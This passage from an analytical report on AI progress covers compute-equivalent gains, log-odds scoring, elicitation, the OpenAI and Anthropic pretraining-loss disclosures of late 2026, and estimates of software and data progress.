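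If extra compute hardly improves a score, even a modest gain from another source gives a very large CEG. If a tenfold increase in compute had added only 2 points in the invented example, the tools' 10 points would have given a CEG of 100,000. The same problem appears in real data from Minerva. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,700 for Minerva's extra training, and 1.2 million when the model also submitted the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. On easier school maths, the corresponding CEGs were only 5 and 6.

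A forecaster also cannot multiply the factors of separate enhancements to get their combined effect, because two enhancements may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but few studies had reported results for enhancements both separately and in combination. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* nevertheless used these CEG figures as the starting point for a forecast.

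Some improvements also have different effects in small and large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguished pretraining methods that help at any scale from those, such as the transformer, that help little at small scale but have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Fitting two curves instead of reporting one factor can account for this difference. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted one curve to models answering directly and another to models using chain of thought, so the estimated gain could change as the models improved.

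For some tasks, a tool's benefit has no equivalent in training compute. A search tool can fetch news published after a model was trained, which no amount of training compute could supply. Davidson and colleagues similarly left many agent harnesses without an estimate because a language model without tools cannot run code or browse the web at all.

The four-run design still works in these cases. Suppose the old and new models both score 0% on questions about today's news without search, but with search the old model scores 40% and the new one 60%. Search alone then adds 40 points, the new model alone adds none, and the other 20 points require both.

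### Percentages near 0 and 100

Percentage points have a weakness of their own. A rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes the number of failures, whereas a rise from 98% to 99% halves it. Statisticians therefore often use the *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the success rate and p/(1 − p) is the odds, or successes per failure. On this scale, the rise from 50% to 51% is 0.04 and the rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

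The choice of scale can create an interaction or remove one. Suppose a new model and a set of tools each triple the odds of success, whatever else is present:

| | Neither | One of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 2% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| Easy test | 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% |

On the hard test, the tools add 3.8 points to the old model's score and 9.7 to the new one's, so the tools and the model upgrade seem to strengthen each other's effect. On the easy test, the tools add 6.4 points to the old model's score and only 2.4 to the new one's, so they seem to weaken each other's effect. In log-odds, the tools add the same amount to both models on each test, so there is no interaction. Walter and Belo argue more generally that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another.

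Real results can change direction in the same way. In Liu's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 without any added components and 28.4 with the search tool, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 10.1 and 36.9. The tool added more points to the larger model's score (26.8 against 23.7), but it multiplied the smaller model's odds of success by about 8 and the larger model's by about 5. These odds are approximate because they treat scores that include partial credit as success rates. Only the comparison in points supports the view that models and tools multiply each other's effects.

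In the earlier invented example, switching to log-odds matters less. The model's Shapley share stays at about 60%, and the interaction falls from 40% of the total gain to 32%. If the scaling curve were straight in log-odds, the tools' CEG would change from 3.2 to 3.5 for the old model and from 32 to 19 for the new one.

Log-odds need two adjustments in practice. A score of exactly 0% or 100% gives an infinite value, so *GIM* (2026), a benchmark, first compresses all scores into the range from 0.1% to 99.9%, while *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) cuts them off at 0.5% and 99.5%. The second adjustment is for guessing on multiple-choice tests, where the lowest expected score is the guessing rate rather than zero, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers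 and guesses the rest will score about 40%.

Log-odds are the better scale for judging whether two improvements reinforce each other, while percentage points are better for telling a user how many more tasks the system will complete.

### Abilities that a weak test misses

All these calculations assume that the run without tools shows everything the model can do without them, which is often untrue. *Elicitation* means getting a trained model to show abilities it already has. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and placing it in an agent harness. If the first testers elicit these abilities badly, people will credit a later harness with abilities the model already had.

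Suppose the old model in the invented example scored 20% without tools, but lost 8 points only because the prompt never explained the answer format. Its true score without tools is then 28%. If the tool instructions explain the format, the tools seem to add 10 points to the old model when they really add 2. Liu's experiment has this kind of flaw, because the instructions for the search tool also contained the command for submitting an answer. Some of the tool's large Shapley value may therefore come from the model being able to submit its answer properly.

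METR (2024) tried to measure how much elicitation matters by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. In a simple harness, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after it. That gain was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best harness, which had more tools and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The best harness raised GPT-4's score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

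These results suggest that harnesses add little once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, but they are weak evidence for the size of the gain from post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model and thought more work would probably have raised its 5%. It also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

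A weak test can also understate the model's contribution to an improvement. In AISI's tests, agents needed a large computing budget to solve about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. Newer models tend to make better use of such budgets, so stopping every agent early understates the new model's ability more than the old one's.

The token budget per task can have a large effect on measured progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI's estimate of the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, and every 67 to 91 days with smaller budgets. Even the faster estimate may understate what the models could do with better software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single simple harness, describes its results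 as a conservative lower bound on the gains from more computation per answer.

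## What laboratories' records of loss and compute show

The methods in the last section work backwards from finished systems to their parts. A developer can also measure a model's loss after pretraining, before any RL, and check whether later gains in ability track it. If ability rises while the pretraining loss stays the same, the cause probably lies outside pretraining. Outsiders couldn't make this comparison for the leading models while the laboratories kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

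### OpenAI's record

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures as part of a safety proposal. He wants developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He wrote that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

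OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. For reasoning models such as o1, it measured the underlying pretrained model, before RL. Long reasoning doesn't affect the loss either, because the model can't reason before it predicts each token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not yet released in November.

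Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts a token with probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token. GPT-3.5 would need about 1.43 bits for each token of OpenAI's code, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 1.10, which means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

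Pachocki's thesis that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining rests on this measurement. He says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the model at 0.76 had also been through RL and could reason at length, so its results in mathematics don't show what the lower loss contributed. Nor had anyone predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

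### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His main reason is that loss doesn't account for RL. To show how much this matters, he compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the values that an article in 机器之心 took from his charts. The article puts the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in September, but the table uses November because Anthropic announced the model on 9 November.

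| Company | Model | Date | Loss on the company's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
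| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower than o3. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

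The AECI is Anthropic's own index, but Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, shows the same pattern. It puts GPT-4o at 128.8, GPT-4.5 at 137.6, o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, all within two points of their AECI scores. Its 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap. The two indexes differ more for newer models. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI and 169.9 on the AECI, so AECI scores from 2026 can't be used in place of ECI scores.

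Better pretraining did help. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower. Some of those 10 points probably came from better post-training, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, gained about 3 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four months with no change in loss.

Loss and ability both improved across the newer Claude models, but not in proportion. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by about 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the AECI rose by 4.8 points.

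### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

The companies' losses are not directly comparable, because each company uses its own code and some code is much easier to predict. Almost any model does well on a file full of standard set-up lines. Claude 1, which Anthropic released in March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, far lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this does not show that it predicts code better. Mowshowitz adds that the score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Long tokens are harder to guess than short ones because each contains more of the text.

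oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their values. Even the slopes need some care. A fall of 0.02 is about 8% of Anthropic's recent losses but only 2% of what OpenAI's models had in 2025. And neither record shows how close a model is to the lowest possible loss on that code. It is safer to ask whether each company's loss began to fall faster than before.

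### Flat loss until late 2025, then a steep fall

The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.01 between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o3, in April 2025. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Yet scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the change to reasoning models.

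Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. The factor depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten. Much of the fall before the break came in a single step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the loss fell more slowly between GPT-4 and the break than the average slope suggests.

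The steep fall in loss also started from a high level. Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, in early 2026, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, had only about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from fourteen months before. Yet GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on Epoch AI's index, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5. This 21-point gap at similar loss is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the same index, and GPT-5.5 came after the break in OpenAI's curve. Gains from outside pretraining evidently continued after pretraining began to improve again.

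Anthropic's released models barely show the much steeper curve that 机器之心 describes for 2026. Their loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a rate of about 0.022 a year. The acceleration appears mainly in Anthropic's unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. That is about 0.05 a year, though the rate covers only three months.

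METR reached a similar view when it added Anthropic's data to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The long pause followed by a steep fall may therefore be specific to OpenAI and not a pattern across the industry.

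### Why the capability index did not speed up

METR found no visible jump in the models' scores at the time of this steep fall in loss, either in the ECI or in its own combined measure, the METR Capability Index. A jump would be expected if loss were a good guide to overall ability. Epoch AI's ECI scores for OpenAI's models also show no jump. They rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13 points a year. The frontier as a whole had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

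In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested as an explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as well as in how well they predict each one. A model that gets better at using extra tokens can score higher on benchmarks with hardly any change in loss. Models can vary how many tokens they write on both indices, so better prediction and better use of tokens both raise the score.

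Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In this invented example, better use of long working contributes 12 points in 2025 and better pretraining contributes 2. In 2026, long working contributes 4 points and pretraining 10. The loss curve would bend sharply between the two years, but the index would still rise in a straight line.

This explanation requires one source of progress to slow down about as much as the other speeds up. A laboratory has a limited number of researchers and chips, so moving them from RL to pretraining may well slow progress from the first and speed up progress from the second. Without such a link, the match would be a strange coincidence. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's models should have improved unusually fast in 2026 on tests that allow no written reasoning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has found its models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought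 as their loss falls. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the improvement sped up in 2026. METR describes its research notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

A delay could produce the same result. A new pretrained model needs post-training before it does well on hard tasks, and methods tuned on the old model may not suit it. If so, the index would rise faster later, once developers had trained the new model with RL that suited it.

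Anthropic's scores offer another reason to doubt that loss determines the rate of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts to which the blogger still adds, nostalgebraist (2024) compared the ECI of each company's best models. The rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both increases and that Anthropic adopted it later. The data are sparse, and Anthropic's increase came at about the time AI agents began to help more with research, which could also explain it. But OpenAI's increase came well over a year before its loss began to fall steeply.

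### Other explanations for the steep fall

OpenAI's curve can be explained without a lasting change in the speed of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released its accumulated improvements together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break in February. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. OpenAI may also have had computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining.

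gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the explanation others need to beat. The difference between the two companies supports it. If AI assistance had suddenly made all pretraining research faster, Anthropic's loss should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's. A backlog at one company would bend only that company's curve. On the other hand, both companies' unreleased models were still improving in November, when OpenAI should already have used up part of its backlog.

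The next year of data should help settle this. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would move from its unreleased model's 0.732 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in early 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach that range in 2028 or 2029.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different worry, that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same tokens and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. The more serious risk is that the passages don't represent the work people want done.

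The tokenizer could also have distorted the loss figures for the flat years. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published chart doesn't correct for this. If, to take an invented figure, the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that compresses the code equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 with GPT-4's tokenizer, and the apparent standstill would be a clear improvement. The correction would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if all three use the same tokenizer, and a change in 2024 could not explain a fall that began in 2026.

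Another limitation is that OpenAI's test measures loss on code. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. A larger share of code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test but improve a model's knowledge of law or medicine much less. This too could make the loss fall faster than the ECI rises. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the choice of training data largely determines how loss relates to performance on tasks, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

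Developers can also change the loss without changing the finished model much. They normally reduce the size of the adjustments to the network towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the final loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a company could make its loss look worse, without harming the model that comes out of RL, by altering this schedule, adding other training objectives or leaving the test code in an unfamiliar format. He was describing how a company might evade a limit, but changing the schedule for ordinary technical reasons would shift the loss curve in the same way.

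### Lower loss without a bigger training run

A lower loss means that pretraining produced a better predictor, but not necessarily that the developer used more computation. The scaling law discussed earlier links loss to parameters and data for a fixed method, and laboratories keep changing their methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

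Anthropic has disclosed one fact about its compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. That figure is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022, and is the threshold at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act class a model as a frontier model.

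According to 机器之心, Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a training run's total compute is now a much poorer measure of a model than its loss. He thinks that if AI keeps making researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. It would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

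McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit on compute, so it doesn't rule out a large contribution from scaling between Claude generations. If one model took 10^25 operations and its successor took 9 × 10^25, both would be under the limit even though compute had grown ninefold. The statement does show that a leading model in 2026 doesn't have to come from a run of record size.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times more than the last. GPT-5 still scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 12 points more than GPT-4.5.

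According to Epoch AI, most large language models used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until about September 2024. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

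OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, post-training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, all of which become harder to supply for a larger model. Competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, also pressed OpenAI to release something soon.

The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even the compute for the final run is hard to define, because if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one's total.

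Epoch AI adds that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. From GPT-4 to o3, neither compute nor loss changed much, while the ECI rose by 21 points. Scaling in the narrow sense therefore probably explains little of that progress. But RL used far more compute than before, so scaling in the broad sense probably explains part of it.

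Pretraining research could still have advanced while the loss stayed flat, because a developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller model that is cheaper to run, rather than to lower the loss. Epoch AI notes that laboratories concentrated on fairly small models in this period, partly because new reasoning methods are easier to develop on them. Some progress in pretraining may therefore have led to lower prices and faster answers, which neither the loss nor the ECI measures.

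The cost figures also suggest why pretraining became important again in 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match pretraining after eight months. From then on, each increase costs as much as a similar increase in pretraining, so a company has more reason to work on both. OpenAI's loss was flat in 2023–2025 and then fell steeply, which fits this explanation, although the backlog that gw describes would produce the same curve.

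### What falls under "everything else"

The records separate the effect of pretraining from that of all other causes, but they don't separate the other causes from one another. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 combines the effects of RL, longer working before each answer and any other change OpenAI made after pretraining. As Epoch AI observes, developers began to use more RL, more inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months.

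The records strengthen two earlier estimates. The losses of 0.902 and 0.904 support Ryan Greenblatt's guess that o3 and o1 were built on pretrained models of similar strength. The equal losses of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are consistent with Epoch AI's assumption that 3.7 was essentially 3.5 with reasoning training added.

A gain at constant loss still depends partly on pretraining. RL started from a model that could already read, write code and follow an argument, so the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows only that *further* pretraining wasn't necessary for those 22 points. Shen and colleagues found that RL works better on models with more pretraining, so the lower losses of 2026 may keep increasing the gains from RL in later models.

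The boundary between the stages can also move. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining loss would lead developers to apply more RL to smaller pretrained models, and perhaps to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it would count as "everything else". When a reasoning model writes text for the next model's pretraining, a benefit of RL can instead appear as a lower pretraining loss.

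The loss can reflect some benefits of longer context but not others. If OpenAI's test gives a model long stretches of code, a larger context window could lower the loss by letting the model see a function's definition that appears thousands of tokens before its use. But the loss doesn't measure how well a model keeps track of a task over several days. Adding search doesn't change the loss either, however useful it makes the system.

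Even the AECI scores in the table depend on each model's settings as well as the model itself. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available ones. Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come partly from this difference in configuration.

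## What statistics across many models show

The loss records come from two companies and cover only their own models. To study the whole field, researchers use a table of each model's release date, training compute and benchmark scores. If newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute, something other than compute must have improved. Researchers usually call this improvement *software progress*, and it includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

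### Splitting progress into compute and software

The simplest version of the method assumes that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain in ability from more compute and b is the quality of the software. Software progress is then the rise in b over time. Epoch AI defines *effective compute*, the quantity in Greenblatt's estimate of 16-fold yearly growth, as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software.

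Compute and software have improved together for years, so a regression on all models at once can hardly separate k from the rise in b. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this in four steps:

1. Place all models on one scale of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. Here GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.
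2. Take families of models that one company trained with the same data and methods at different sizes. Only compute differs within a family, so the slope gives k. Three families from Meta had enough data, and their average k was 0.168.
3. Use this k to work out b for each leading model. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the rise into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. Each year, a developer needed only about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same ability.

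The answer depends heavily on k, as the results for the three families show. The last column is a rough calculation of software's share of the yearly gain. It assumes that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites for notable models.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | Software's share of progress |
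|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 54% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 48% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 70% |

Compute and software contributed about equally under the LLaMA 2 slope, but software contributed more than twice as much as compute under the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues trusted the LLaMA 3.1 figures less but had no strong reason to exclude them. Once they allow for statistical error, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

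A second method is to choose a level of ability and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. This works badly with few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

Epoch AI collected the published estimates, which mostly cover pretraining. Their central values range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their error bars extend from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The post-training part is especially uncertain because developers publish little about how much compute they use on it.

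### Laboratories differ in the quality of their software

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, 3-fold a year, comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory's software would be equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better software than others, and that they choose how much to scale up knowing how good their software is.

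The resulting error can make software progress look too slow or too fast. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, a regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates software progress. But a laboratory with much better methods may be able to lead the field without much data. If that is common, the regression underestimates the benefit of scale and overestimates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true software gain of 45% a year. The estimated gain was 16.5% when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

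Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent for training data is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's regression gave about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that the paper may therefore have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate behind a 3-fold yearly gain by nine leaves a gain of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset.

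Using model families avoids part of the problem, because each slope comes from one company's models, all trained the same way. But it still requires assuming that the slope for Meta's models holds for models from OpenAI, Google and everyone else.

### Ideas that are worth more at larger scale

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to find out where software progress came from. They started from the 2024 paper's estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

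First, they took a small transformer, undid its main innovations one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, they reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

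They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level they use for 2023, gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. By their calculation, the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The switches to transformers and to Chinchilla's balance, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

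These figures come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations for transformers and under 10^17 for LSTMs, so the trends extend beyond the data by more than 10,000-fold for transformers and 100,000-fold for LSTMs. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

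If the finding holds, it undermines the usual contrast between scale and ideas. The transformer was an idea, but most of its measured benefit appeared later, as developers used more compute. A regression on dates counts that growing benefit as new software progress, even in years when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As training compute grows, these models appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold, a yearly gain of zero.

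In terms of the four-run design, much of the gain is an interaction that needs both the new network and the large training run. If growth in compute slows, measured software progress should therefore slow with it. Small developers also gain much less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold.

### The case for better data

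Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets, partly because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explain a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what benchmarks test.

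Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data to AI laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion. But Millidge relies mainly on experience in the field and admits to having no detailed evidence. To test the idea, Millidge proposes training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on each year's data to see whether newer designs or newer data bring the larger gain.

In September 2026, two researchers published a similar test with small models. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per run. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two effects were mostly independent, with little sign that new recipes needed new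 data.

That supports Millidge, with some reservations. The benchmarks were fairly easy, and the researchers thought careful text selection might matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text too. They also pointed out that model research saves compute and makes very large training runs possible.

The experiment doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues either. Researchers already had the transformer by 2019, so its advantage over the LSTM could not appear in the comparison. One group also measured loss, while the other measured benchmark scores. Data chosen to resemble exam questions can raise exam scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text.

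Epoch AI thinks that better data and ideas that need larger training runs both matter. It observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Neither explanation supports the narrow claim that scaling alone improves models, but they lead to different forecasts. If data drive progress, a laboratory could keep improving its models without larger runs, as long as it can obtain or generate better data. In that case, some of the improvement may be confined to tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

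### A faster trend since reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen steadily. Because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, Epoch AI fitted each curve only to the earlier models and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added another model to the data and repeated the test.

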